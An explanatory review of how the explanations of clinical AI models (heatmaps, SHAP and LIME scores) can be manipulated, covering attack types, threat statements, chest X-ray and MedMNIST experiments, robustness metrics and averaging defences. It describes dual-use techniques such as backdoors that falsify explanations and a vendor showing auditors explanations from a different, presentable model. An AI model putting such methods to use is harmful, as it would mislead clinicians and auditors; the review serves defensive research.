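# Defending the explanations of clinical AI against manipulation: the options and where each fails

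## What clinical AI explanations are and how they can be manipulated

Many medical AI systems give a prediction for each patient, such as the probability that a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, along with an explanation, meaning whatever the system displays as its reason for the prediction. The explanation is usually a heatmap laid over the image for a scan, or a ranked list of the features (age, a blood test, earlier admissions) that raised or lowered the risk for a patient record. Radiologists look at the heatmap when they decide whether to accept a finding, developers use explanations to look for faults in a model, and auditors use them to check what a model relies on. All of these uses require the explanation to match the prediction. Since 2017, researchers have shown that an attacker can break this match, often by changing the input so slightly that nobody would notice.

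*Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2024) describes a neural network that estimated a 58.1% probability of atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, from a chest X-ray. The researchers then changed the pixel values by tiny amounts. The probability held steady, but the bright area of the heatmap moved to the top right corner of the image under all seven heatmap methods they tried. A radiologist who saw that heatmap might reject a correct finding, since the corner of a chest X-ray has nothing to do with a collapsed lung. A real attacker would presumably move the bright area somewhere more believable, such as the healthy lung.

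### How the explanations work

*Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) uses f for the model and g for the explanation. For an input x, f(x) is the model's score for some diagnosis. For the methods below, g(x) is a list of numbers that rate how much each pixel or feature influences the score. This kind of explanation is called an attribution, and an attribution drawn over an image as a heatmap is called a saliency map.

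The plain gradient is the simplest attribution. For each pixel i it gives |∂f(x)/∂xᵢ|, which is how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter or darker. It takes little compute but has a known weakness called saturation. When a prediction is nearly certain, changing any single pixel barely changes the score, so the gradient can be close to zero in the very region that determined the prediction.

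Integrated Gradients gets round this by starting from a baseline image b, often an all-black one, and moving in a straight line from b to the real image x. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies by the distance each pixel travelled:

g(x)ᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + t(x − b))/∂xᵢ dt

The scores add up to f(x) − f(b), the difference between the model's output on the image and its output on the baseline. A different baseline gives a different heatmap.

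Grad-CAM builds its heatmap from the last convolutional layer of an image classifier. This layer holds a stack of small grids, each recording how strongly a learned pattern appears at each position. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the diagnosis score with respect to that grid, adds the weighted grids, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result over the scan. The heatmap shows a few smooth patches, whereas the plain gradient gives scattered dots.

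LIME and SHAP only need to query the model, so they work without gradients. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation.

SHAP scores features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. For any set S of features, let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in S keep the patient's values and the rest take values from a reference group of patients. The score of feature i is the average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) over every order in which the features could be added, where S is the set of features added before i. Suppose a model predicts an average readmission risk of 10% for the reference group and 30% for one patient. SHAP divides the 20-point difference among the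 patient's features, perhaps 12 for earlier admissions, 9 for poor kidney function and minus 1 for age.

Gradient methods and Grad-CAM are the main explanation methods for scans, because they need a neural network and neural networks are the standard tool for images. LIME and SHAP work with any kind of model and are the usual choice for tables of patient data. But LIME can also be used on images, and Integrated Gradients, a gradient method, can explain a neural network that takes lab results as input.

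All five methods involve choices that readers rarely see, such as the baseline, the reference group, or what counts as a "close" copy. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Explanations often disagree without tampering, so disagreement alone does not prove it. An attacker can also exploit these choices. For example, picking the reference patients for SHAP gives an attacker some control over the scores.

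### What counts as manipulation

An attacker replaces the input x with a slightly different x′. The explanation has suffered manipulation, in the basic sense that Baniecki and Biecek write down, when

f(x′) ≈ f(x) but g(x′) ≠ g(x).

The definition also requires that no pixel or feature change by more than a perturbation budget, ε. Without this limit, replacing a scan with another patient's could count as manipulation, even though a different patient's scan ought to have a different heatmap.

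This is a prediction-preserving attack, one of several possible kinds. Noppel and Wressnegger's *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge") sorts attacks by how they affect the prediction and the explanation.

| Attack | Prediction | Explanation | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only | changes | attacker ignores it | a wrong finding, perhaps with an odd heatmap |
| Prediction-preserving | stays | changes | the original finding with a false reason |
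| Explanation-preserving | changes | stays | a wrong finding with a normal-looking reason |
| Dual | changes | changes | a wrong finding with a reason of the attacker's choosing |

An explanation-preserving attack changes the model's prediction f but leaves its explanation g nearly the same (f(x′) ≠ f(x) and g(x′) ≈ g(x)), while a dual attack changes both. Attacks that change the prediction seem more dangerous for patients, because the diagnosis is wrong and the heatmap doesn't alert the clinician. A prediction-preserving attack causes harm when people act on the altered explanation. For example, a clinician may biopsy the wrong place, or an auditor may reject a sound model.

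The meaning of ≈ also has to be chosen. It can mean that the predicted disease stays the same, or that every predicted probability stays nearly the same. The second condition is much stricter for the attacker. The difference matters in a clinic, where a drop from 90% to 55% wouldn't change the predicted disease but would make most doctors look again.

### The first attacks

Baniecki and Biecek credit Ghorbani, Abid and Zou's *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) with the first attack on explanations. The attack searched for the change within the budget ε that altered the explanation most while leaving the predicted label the same. One version lowered the importance of the pixels that had ranked highest, another moved the heatmap's centre of mass, and a third concentrated the heatmap on a region chosen in advance. In one photograph that the network correctly labelled a trailer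 truck, the heatmap moved from the truck to a cloud above it.

The test set was 512 everyday photographs from the standard ImageNet collection, which has no medical images. The attacks changed no labels and barely changed the model's confidence. Of the three attribution methods in the main comparison, Integrated Gradients was the most resistant, but the attacks still changed its explanations. Ghorbani and colleagues also attacked explanations that identify the training examples with the most influence on a prediction. With an attack budget of 8, an average of only two of the five most influential examples stayed in the top five.

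As a control, the study also added random noise of the same size as the attacks. On average, less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000, but the overall shape of the heatmaps barely changed. The deliberate attacks moved the heatmaps visibly. A defender who counts only reshuffled pixels will therefore mistake random noise for an attack.

Ghorbani and colleagues motivate their work with a medical example, in which a model calls a pathology image malignant and a doctor uses the heatmap to choose the site of a biopsy. They attribute the problem to the network rather than the explanation method, because the gradient at x′ correctly describes the network at x′, but the network's slopes differ greatly between two nearly identical images. Researchers still disagree about whether to repair the explanation method or the network, and the defences differ accordingly.

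Two years later, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that an attacker can make the heatmap match almost any picture, rather than only disturb it. They set three conditions: the network's whole output stays nearly constant, the new heatmap closely resembles a chosen target, and the change to the image is too small to see. In one demonstration, a photograph of a dog got the heatmap of a cat. In another, the heatmap spelled out a sentence saying that someone had manipulated it.

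Dombrowski and colleagues tested each of six explanation methods on 100 random ImageNet images with a standard network called VGG-16, using the heatmap of a second photograph as the target. The classification never changed, and the median shift in the network's output was around one thousandth, which meets the tighter reading of ≈. They got comparable results on three other networks, including DenseNet-121, which the chest X-ray experiments below also used. They trace the effect to the sharp curvature of the network's output surface, where a small sideways step can greatly change the gradient's direction.

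An attack can also change a model's prediction while preserving its explanation. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) gave an early demonstration that included medical images. Attacks that target only the prediction often leave a strange heatmap, and some people had hoped to detect attacks that way. That check fails when the attack targets both the prediction and the heatmap. On ImageNet, the paper's attack forced the wrong class in at least 96% of trials while keeping the heatmaps close to the originals.

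The researchers then attacked a competition-winning classifier that sorts images of skin lesions into seven diseases. For all four explanation methods they tested, the overlap between the heatmaps before and after the attack was above 0.62, where 1 is a perfect match and they counted anything over 0.5 as plausible. They say the attack works because an explanation describes only part of what the classifier does, which leaves room to change one without disturbing the other. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) extends the result to time series, including heart traces (ECGs). Its two targets are a wrong prediction and an intact explanation, so the attack is explanation-preserving in Noppel and Wressnegger's scheme.

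### Where an attacker can reach

All of these attacks change the input. Noppel and Wressnegger name two other points of access, the model and the system as a whole, and each limits the attacker differently.

An attacker can alter a scan or a record before the model receives it. To avoid being noticed, the attacker has to keep the change within a set limit on its size or confine it to a small patch of the image. Success depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the model. An attacker who knows the model's weights (white-box access) can calculate the most damaging change directly. With black-box access, the attacker sees only what the system returns. One option is then to design the change using a substitute model and hope that it also works on the real one.

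An attacker who can alter the model's weights doesn't need to change the patient's data, but the altered model must pass the acceptance test before it goes into use, so it has to be about as accurate as the original or give the same answers on nearly every case. This is a weak constraint. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives a theoretical argument that retraining can produce arbitrary explanations. Roughly, real images fill only a thin slice of the space of all possible pixel patterns. A model's accuracy depends on its values on that slice, but its gradient also depends on how the output changes as the input moves off the slice, which an attacker can choose freely.

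An attacker at this level can also plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour triggered by a particular mark on the input. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) describes backdoors that falsify the explanation, with or without changing the prediction. Poisoning means tampering with the data behind a model or its explanations, and its value to an attacker is less settled. Noppel and Wressnegger call the use of poisoned training data against explanations an open question, while Baniecki and Biecek list several poisoning attacks on explanations. Some of these leave the model unchanged and bias the data sample that the explanation method uses.

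An attacker who controls the whole system, including the software that computes the explanation, can make the explanations show almost anything. The system can take its predictions from the real model and its explanations from a different, more presentable one. No accuracy test will detect this, because the predictions are still those of the original model. Attacks that hide a biased model's behaviour from LIME and SHAP belong to this group. The attacker is more likely to be the system's owner, who wants to look fair to an auditor, than an outsider.

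### Experiments on chest X-rays

The most thorough clinical evidence concerns manipulation of the input. Zhang, Chao and colleagues used 191,229 frontal images from CheXpert, a public collection of chest radiographs from Stanford. They trained two common networks, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121, to detect five findings: atelectasis, cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), consolidation, edema and pleural effusion. They then tested seven explanation methods, including the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, on 202 images. *Overlooked Trustworthiness of Explainability in Medical AI* (2021) and *Overlooked Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps* (2022) are earlier papers from the same group, so the three papers don't independently confirm one another.

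The researchers ran two attacks, both with full knowledge of the model's weights. The prediction-preserving attack moved the heatmap towards a square in the top right corner while keeping the prediction the same. The explanation-preserving attack flipped the prediction, from present to absent or the reverse, while keeping the heatmap the same. They measured the predictions by AUC, which is 1 when the model ranks every diseased patient above every healthy one and 0.5 when it does no better than chance. They compared heatmaps with a similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. The table gives the range over the seven methods, each averaged over the five findings.

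| Attack and network | AUC before | AUC after | Similarity to original heatmap | Similarity to corner target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-preserving, ResNet-152 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.32–0.54 | 0.65–0.94 |
| Prediction-preserving, DenseNet-121 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.32–0.53 | 0.65–0.93 |
| Explanation-preserving, ResNet-152 | 0.88 | 0.02–0.05 | 0.78–0.88 | – |
| Explanation-preserving, DenseNet-121 | 0.88 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.76–0.88 | – |

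An AUC of 0.02 means the model now ranks nearly every sick patient below nearly every healthy one, as expected from a successful flip. In one example, the probability of atelectasis fell from 67.1% to 2% while the bright regions stayed where they were. Heatmaps that the attack had moved into the corner still scored up to 0.54 for similarity to the originals. Scores of 0.76 and above are clearly higher than this baseline, but they don't mean the heatmaps were identical. Grad-CAM was the hardest to move to the corner target, at 0.65 on both networks, but its heatmap also ended up furthest from the original.

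Zhang, Chao and colleagues summarize each method with a single coefficient, the correlation between changes in the prediction and changes in the heatmap. It never rose above 0.26 in either experiment. The attacks were built to change one and hold the other fixed, so a low correlation is largely expected and adds less than it seems to. Similar tests on 7,022 brain MRI images led the researchers to the same conclusions.

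They also tested the attack on a research prototype from a commercial vendor, without access to its weights. They altered X-rays using three models of their own and fed these to the vendor's system. The heatmaps stayed very similar (similarity above 0.88 on all four findings tested), and the average AUC fell by 8.6%. That drop is far smaller than the one when the attacker knew the weights, which took the AUC from 0.88 to almost nothing. Keeping the model secret gave the vendor substantial but incomplete protection in this test.

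Finally, after practising on 150 labelled pairs, two radiologists tried to pick out the altered image in 270 pairs, each showing an original beside its altered version. The one with 15 years of experience in chest imaging got 44.8% right, and the one with two years of postdoctoral experience got 23.3%. The researchers conclude that the changes are hard to see, which seems fair for the first reader, since guessing would give about 50%. The second reader's score is too far below 50% to be bad luck. Either that reader could see a difference and consistently took the wrong image for the altered one, or the scoring counted undecided pairs as errors. In practice, a radiologist would have a harder task, with no original to compare the image with.

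## Stating the threat and measuring how far an explanation can be moved

A defender should write down the threat before choosing a defence or a test, because a defence that stops one attacker may do nothing about another. Encrypting the link between a scanner and the image archive, for example, won't stop a vendor from hiding a flaw in its own model. A patient can still upload an altered photograph however strict the contract with the vendor is.

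### Writing a threat statement

The threat statement should cover who gains from an attack, what they can access, what they know about the model and which type of attack they want. Starting with who gains is easiest, because the motive usually determines the type of attack. The examples in this table are invented.

| Who gains | What they can reach | What they know | Attack they want | What limits them |
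|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider who profits from a false diagnosis | Their own images, before upload | Only what the system returns | Explanation-preserving | The change must be hard to see |
| An insider who wants doctors to distrust the system | The image archive, perhaps the model file | Possibly the weights | Prediction-preserving | Access logs, alert colleagues |
| A vendor hiding a flaw | The whole system | Everything | Prediction-preserving, for every patient | Predictions must pass the acceptance test |

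A statement of the threat should specify in detail what the attacker can reach. Noppel and Wressnegger point out that some attackers can tailor a change to one input, while others must apply the same change to every input. Someone who intercepts a single scan can tailor the change to that scan, but someone who has tampered with the scanner may have to add a fixed pattern to images they will never see. With patient records, an attacker may control only some of the features, such as the answers a patient gives on a form.

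An attacker can also combine two points of access. Noppel's dissertation *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (2026) describes an attack that first poisons the training data so that a small mark on an image flips the prediction. When the model is in use, the attacker adds a faint change to each image so that the heatmap doesn't highlight the mark. The second step required the model's weights, and the changes did not work on other models.

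Poisoning the training data alone looks like a much weaker way to falsify explanations. Noppel reports a Master's thesis in which the attack worked in some settings, but only when the attacker altered every batch of training data. Using a different model of graphics card was enough to make the attack fail.

The threat statement should also record how exact the false explanation has to be. An untargeted attacker accepts any explanation far from the true one. A targeted attacker wants one specific explanation, and a semi-targeted attacker wants a result that depends on the patient, such as the usual heatmap with one suspicious patch removed. The defender therefore measures the distance from the original explanation for an untargeted attack, and the distance to the attacker's goal for a targeted one.

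A complete threat statement for a skin-cancer app can be as short as this: a patient can alter photographs before uploading them and can query the app freely, but can't see its weights. The patient wants the app to classify a harmless mole as malignant, with a normal heatmap, so that an insurer will pay to have the mole removed. Testing with full access to the weights would overstate what this patient can do, but it is still worth doing because weights can leak.

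There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone manipulating the explanations of a clinical AI system in use, although regulators' incident databases may hold reports that drew no attention. The warnings that radiology departments receive are about other threats. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) reports on a meeting where four people who wrote new cybersecurity guidelines for imaging described the threats, chiefly ransomware. The Swedish medical university Karolinska Institutet (2026) describes an attack in which coordinated visitors with scripted histories feed false data to the AI that writes a clinic's notes, but calls it "hypothetical threat modelling, not a documented incident".

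The lack of cases is only weak evidence of safety, because a successful attack of this kind looks like normal operation. But without cases, a threat statement rests on guesses about motive. Noppel similarly admits that nobody has yet matched these attacks to concrete applications, and that doing so will require working closely with practitioners.

### Why one stability rule cannot stop every attacker

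Most defences aim for stability, meaning that a small change to the input should cause at most a small change in the explanation. Let d be a measure of distance between two explanations and m the largest movement the defender will accept. The rule is then

d(g(x), g(x′)) ≤ m for every x′ within the budget ε of x.

Many researchers apply the rule only where x and x′ get the same predicted class. This is enough against a prediction-preserving attacker, but it doesn't protect against a dual attacker, because the rule no longer applies once the predicted class changes. The obvious response is to drop the condition and require stability even when the class changes.

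Noppel and Wressnegger show that the stability rule helps the explanation-preserving attacker. Suppose an X-ray shows pneumonia and the heatmap marks the lower left lung. An attacker flips the prediction to "no pneumonia" and wants the heatmap to stay the same. The stability rule also requires this, so a system that follows it perfectly will show an unchanged heatmap beside a false finding.

A defender could add a second rule requiring the explanation to change by some minimum amount whenever the prediction flips. Noppel and Wressnegger note that this rule in turn suits an untargeted dual attacker. They leave open how far the requirements for different attackers conflict.

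The second rule has another problem when a finding is either present or absent. The two probabilities add up to 1, so their gradients differ only in sign. A heatmap of the gradient's absolute value is therefore identical for "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" on the same image, and an unmanipulated explanation may barely change when the prediction does.

Noppel's experiments illustrate this on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny everyday photographs with no medical images. Noppel trained two groups of models to resist prediction-preserving attacks, then ran an explanation-preserving attack on them. The heatmaps hardly moved, with a mean squared difference of 0.02 or less, while accuracy fell to 3% in one group and 15% in the other. Anyone who checked only the heatmaps would have concluded that the defence had worked. On undefended models the same kind of attack cut accuracy to 0%, so the training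 had not made the attack easier, but it had failed to stop it.

The conflict disappears if the attacker can't flip the prediction within the budget, because then there is no false finding to hide. So stable explanations are safest in a system that also protects its predictions, and a test should always report the stability of both.

### Measuring the movement

The distance d can be defined in several ways, and they often disagree about which of two changes is larger.

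Top-k overlap compares only the highest-scoring pixels or features. If T is the set of the k highest-scoring features before the attack and T′ the set after it, the overlap is |T ∩ T′| / k. Suppose the original explanation of a twelve-pixel strip gives pixels 2, 4 and 6 a score of 1 and all others 0. With k = 3, T is {2, 4, 6}. If an attack moves the score of 1 from pixel 6 to pixel 10, T′ is {2, 4, 10} and the overlap is 2/3. If the attack instead shifts all three scores one pixel to the right, T′ is {3, 5, 7} and the overlap is 0, although a reader would hardly see the difference.

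Two random sets of k features out of n share k/n of their members on average. For the top 1,000 pixels of a 224 × 224 image that is about 2%, but for the top 5 of 20 features in a patient record it is 25%. An overlap of 25% between two explanations of the patient record would therefore be no better than chance.

Euclidean distance subtracts the two explanations pixel by pixel, squares the differences, adds them and takes the square root. It is 0 for identical explanations and has no fixed upper limit. Some researchers instead use the mean squared error, which is the squared distance divided by the number of pixels.

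SSIM, the structural similarity index, was the measure in the chest X-ray experiments described earlier. It compares two images window by window and averages the results. For each window,

SSIM = [(2μμ′ + c₁)(2s + c₂)] / [(μ² + μ′² + c₁)(σ² + σ′² + c₂)]

where μ and μ′ are the average brightness of the two windows, σ² and σ′² are their variances, s is their covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. Engineers designed SSIM to match how people judge the quality of photographs, and Noppel warns that its assumptions fit natural images better than heatmaps.

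Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, proposed a spatial agreement score, ρ, for the problem of bright pixels that move only slightly. They first replace each pixel's score with the average over a 3 × 3 block around it. Next they divide by the total, so that each heatmap sums to 1 and works like a probability distribution. Finally they compute ρ = 1 − JSD. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between distributions p and q, with average a = (p + q)/2, is

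JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/aᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/aᵢ).

It is 0 when the distributions match and 1 when they don't overlap at all, whereas a higher ρ means a closer match. The next table shows three of the measures for the twelve-pixel strip, with ρ averaged over three neighbouring pixels because the strip has only one dimension.

| Explanation after the attack | Top-3 overlap | Euclidean distance | Spatial agreement |
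|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels 2, 4, 6 at half brightness | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Pixels 2, 4, 10 | 0.67 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Pixels 3, 5, 7 | 0.00 | 2.45 | 0.83 |
| Pixels 9, 10, 11 | 0.00 | 2.45 | 0.00 |

Top-3 overlap and Euclidean distance both give a one-pixel slide as bad a score as a move to the other end of the strip. Spatial agreement gives the two different scores, and it scores the slide as milder than moving one bright pixel to a distant spot. That ranking seems better for a heatmap that a radiologist looks at.

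Spatial agreement also has a weakness. Two heatmaps that both spread their scores thinly over the whole image overlap nearly everywhere, so their ρ is fairly high even if they have nothing else in common.

For patient records, Repetto and colleagues suggest SSIM or Euclidean distance. SSIM is an odd choice because it compares neighbourhoods of adjacent values, and the order of columns in a table is arbitrary. Top-k overlap makes more sense, as does a rank correlation such as Kendall's, which counts how many pairs of features keep their order.

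Unlike these numbers, the fooling rate measures how often targeted attacks succeed. It is the share of attacked inputs whose explanation ends up within a threshold distance of the attacker's target. Noppel set the threshold by asking seven people to label heatmaps as close to the target or too distant, taking the majority label for each, and choosing the cut-off that best balanced the two kinds of error.

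The threshold was a mean squared error of 0.084 for a square target and 0.141 for a target filling the right half of the image, so a threshold for one target can't be reused for another. The labellers also disagreed a good deal about a left-half target (a kappa of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). A hospital would need to repeat the exercise with its own radiologists and with targets that could plausibly mislead them, such as the wrong lobe of the lung.

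### A benchmark on skin, retina and chest images

Repetto and colleagues applied three of these measures (Euclidean distance, SSIM and spatial agreement) to medical images from MedMNIST, a family of standardized public datasets. They used 10,015 photographs of skin lesions (DermaMNIST), 109,309 retinal scans (OctMNIST) and 5,856 chest X-rays of children (PneumoniaMNIST), all at 224 × 224 pixels.

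They trained eight models on each dataset. Four were convolutional networks (ResNet50, DenseNet121, VGG16 and ConvNeXt), and four were vision transformers, which split an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. Accuracy on untouched images was between 91% and 95%.

The study covered ten explanation methods. It applied eight to the convolutional networks: the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, its variants Grad-CAM++ and FinerCAM, Input × Gradient, DeepLIFT (which compares the network's activations with those for a baseline image) and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image). For the transformers, it used AttnLRP and LibraGrad, which were designed for that architecture.

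The attack was untargeted and used the model's weights. It found the k pixels that ranked highest in the original explanation and lowered their average score without changing the predicted class or altering any pixel by more than 2/255 of the brightness range. It ran for up to 100 steps on 100 random images per method. For comparison, the researchers also made three ordinary changes to all the test images: lower contrast, JPEG compression and speckle noise.

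The table gives the average SSIM between the original and altered explanations for ResNet50 on the skin images.

| Method | Attack | Lower contrast | JPEG | Speckle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| FinerCAM | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Plain gradient | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
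| Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| *Model accuracy* | *0.91* | *0.90* | *0.77* | *0.73* |

The attack's effect is clearest in the Grad-CAM family, whose heatmaps hardly move when the contrast is lowered but move a lot under an invisible attack. For the three methods in the bottom rows (the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient), saving the image as a JPEG disturbed the explanation slightly more than the attack did. JPEG compression and speckle also lowered the model's accuracy considerably, so they are not gentle changes. Still, a hospital that used SSIM to look for attacks on these three methods couldn't tell an attack from a compressed file.

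The choice of measure changes the ranking of explanation methods. Under attack, Grad-CAM++ scores better than DeepLIFT on SSIM (0.53 against 0.47) but much worse on Euclidean distance (50.1 against 11.5). When one of Grad-CAM++'s smooth patches moves, every pixel in it adds to the distance, so Euclidean distance is a poor way to compare methods whose maps have different textures. The plain gradient has an SSIM of only 0.29 but a spatial agreement of 0.75, the second highest of the eight methods. Repetto and colleagues take this as a sign that its overall structure often survives, but part of the agreement may arise because the plain gradient scatters dots over the whole image.

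On the transformers, AttnLRP resisted the attack far better than LibraGrad. Over the three datasets, SSIM ranged from 0.53 to 1.00 for AttnLRP and from 0.27 to 0.59 for LibraGrad. Under ordinary changes, LibraGrad usually had better spatial agreement, while AttnLRP usually had better SSIM.

Repetto and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad is the most robust method for convolutional networks under attack, and that Grad-CAM++ holds up best against ordinary changes when judged by SSIM or spatial agreement. The conclusion about Grad-CAM++ fits the table well, but the one about SmoothGrad needs a closer look.

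### SmoothGrad and the missing baseline

SmoothGrad's scores in the table differ surprisingly little between an attack designed to disrupt the explanation and ordinary changes to the image. The SSIM is 0.62 for the attack, 0.62 for reduced contrast, and 0.61 for speckle noise, which cuts the model's accuracy from about 91% to 73%. The Euclidean distance is 9.49 for the attack and between 9.54 and 9.60 for the ordinary changes. On ConvNeXt, the four SSIM scores are all 0.81 or 0.82. On DenseNet121 and VGG16, lowering the contrast moved the explanation slightly more than the attack did.

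SmoothGrad's own randomness is a likely reason, though this is an inference that nobody has tested on these data. The method draws fresh noise each time it runs, so two runs on the same untouched image give different heatmaps. If those two heatmaps have an SSIM of about 0.62, no comparison could be expected to score higher, and the attack may have had almost no effect. Repetto and colleagues report neither a comparison of repeated runs nor how many noisy copies they averaged, so their figures are not enough to test this explanation.

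Randomness can't fully account for SmoothGrad's results, because large enough changes are still visible. Repetto and colleagues found that its explanations drifted further as they raised the budget towards 16/255, and that speckle noise lowered its spatial agreement on DenseNet121 from 0.74 under attack to 0.61.

Without a baseline, a value of 0.62 could mean either that the attack failed completely and SmoothGrad is more robust than it appears, or that the attack moved the explanation by a modest amount that the noise conceals. In both cases, the clinician gets a somewhat different heatmap each time the software runs.

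The defender can correct for this noise with one extra run of the explanation method per image. Two runs on the untouched image give a baseline distance d₀ between their results, and d₁ is the distance between the explanations of the original and the attacked image. If the noise is independent from run to run and about equally strong in both cases, the squares of the noise distance and the real movement add up, so the real movement is roughly √(d₁² − d₀²). With d₀ = 9.3 and d₁ = 9.5, for example, it would be about 1.9, and most of the measured distance would be noise.

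Fixing the random seed would remove the variation between repeated runs from the measurement, but an attacker who learned the seed could design the change around the exact noise it produces.

Methods without randomness, such as Grad-CAM, give the same heatmap on every run and don't need this baseline, but they still need one for harmless changes, as the JPEG results show. Comparing different patients' explanations gives a useful lower reference point, because it shows how similar unrelated explanations are.

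### Rules for a fair test

A test should use an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Noppel does this by retuning the attack's settings for every defended model, with full access to the weights. An attack tuned on the undefended model may fail on a defended one even if the defence is weak. In one later study, an informed attacker broke five defences for medical images. If a defence involves randomness, as SmoothGrad does, the attacker should average over many random draws at each step so that noise doesn't misdirect the search.

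The attack also has to be competent, because a weak one can make an unprotected model look fairly safe. Noppel first tried a dual attack that combined the usual method of forcing a wrong prediction, pushing the model as far as possible from the right answer, with a term for the false explanation. The push on the prediction overwhelmed the other term, and the fooling rate on undefended models was only 23%. When Noppel instead steered the prediction towards the most likely wrong class, the fooling rate rose to 99%.

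Attacks on gradient explanations can fail because of the type of units in the network. The attacker has to calculate how the gradient changes with the input. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. The raw score of such a network is made up of linear pieces, so its gradient is constant within each piece and doesn't show the attacker how to change the input. Dombrowski and colleagues solved this by replacing the ReLU units with a smooth approximation while they computed the attack. Repetto and colleagues don't mention doing this, so their results for the plain gradient may understate what a determined attacker could do.

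The attack also needs enough steps. In Noppel's tests, the damage to predictions levelled off early, but the explanation kept moving closer to the target until at least 200 steps, and the final results used 500. Those were dual attacks on Grad-CAM with small photographs, so these step counts don't directly show whether the 100 steps that Repetto and colleagues used on medical images were enough. The safe approach is to plot the result against the number of steps and keep adding steps until the curve is flat.

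Results should include several measures, and predictions and explanations should be measured on the same altered inputs. Noppel found that earlier studies of training-based defences tested predictions and explanations on separate sets of attacks. A model can pass both tests and still fail against a single attack that targets the prediction and the explanation together.

Finally, the defender has to check that the explanation still depends on the patient. A model that shows the same heatmap for everyone gets a perfect stability score because no attack can move it, and some training methods reward this sameness. Noppel checks for changes by measuring the average distance between the original and defended models' explanations on untouched images. A large distance means the defence has changed what clinicians see even when nobody is attacking.

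This check works only if the original explanations were worth keeping. If the original model relied on a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray, there is no benefit in staying close to its heatmaps, and regions marked by radiologists are a better reference. Comparing explanations across patients also helps, because if they are as similar as those from two runs on the same patient, the explanations no longer depend on the patient.

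## Combining several explanations into one

The easiest defence leaves the model unchanged. The defender computes several explanations of the same prediction and combines or compares them, in the hope that an attacker who can falsify one will struggle to falsify them all. There are three ways to do this. A system can average the heatmaps of different methods, such as the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, and show only the average. It can run one method on many noisy copies of the scan and average the results, as SmoothGrad does. Or it can keep the explanations separate and raise an alarm when they conflict.

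Averaging the explanations is meant to weaken a manipulation even if nobody notices it, whereas an alarm is meant to reveal the manipulation and depends on someone having time to investigate.

### Why an average should help

Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, proposed averaging different methods as a defence and gave a short proof in its favour. Suppose J methods produce heatmaps E₁, …, E_J for the same scan, each scaled so that its pixels add up to 1, and let Ē be their average. Suppose also that a true explanation T exists, and measure the error of a heatmap by its squared Euclidean distance from T. Each method's deviation from the truth splits into two parts:

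Eⱼ − T = (Eⱼ − Ē) + (Ē − T)

Squaring this gives the square of each part plus a cross term. When we average over the methods, the cross term disappears, because deviations from an average always add up to zero. This leaves

(1/J) Σ ‖Eⱼ − T‖² = ‖Ē − T‖² + (1/J) Σ ‖Eⱼ − Ē‖².

The left side is the typical error of a single method. The last term measures how much the methods disagree, and it can't be negative. So the error of the averaged heatmap is never larger than this typical error, and it is smaller unless all the heatmaps are identical.

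For example, suppose a pixel's true score is 0.7 and three methods give it 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Their squared errors are 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01, which average 0.10. The average of the three scores is 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.04, and the remaining 0.06 is the disagreement among the methods. But the method that gave 0.8 has an error of only 0.01, so it is more accurate alone than the combination is. The proof shows only that combining methods improves on their average error, not that it improves on the best method.

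The proof also assumes a single true explanation, which is doubtful when the methods measure different things, and the equal weights treat every method as equally good. More importantly for a defender, the proof doesn't account for an attacker. The equation holds for any fixed picture T, including the one an attacker wants the clinician to see, so on a manipulated scan the average is also at least as close to the attacker's target as the typical single heatmap is. Evidence that averaging works as a defence therefore has to come from experiments.

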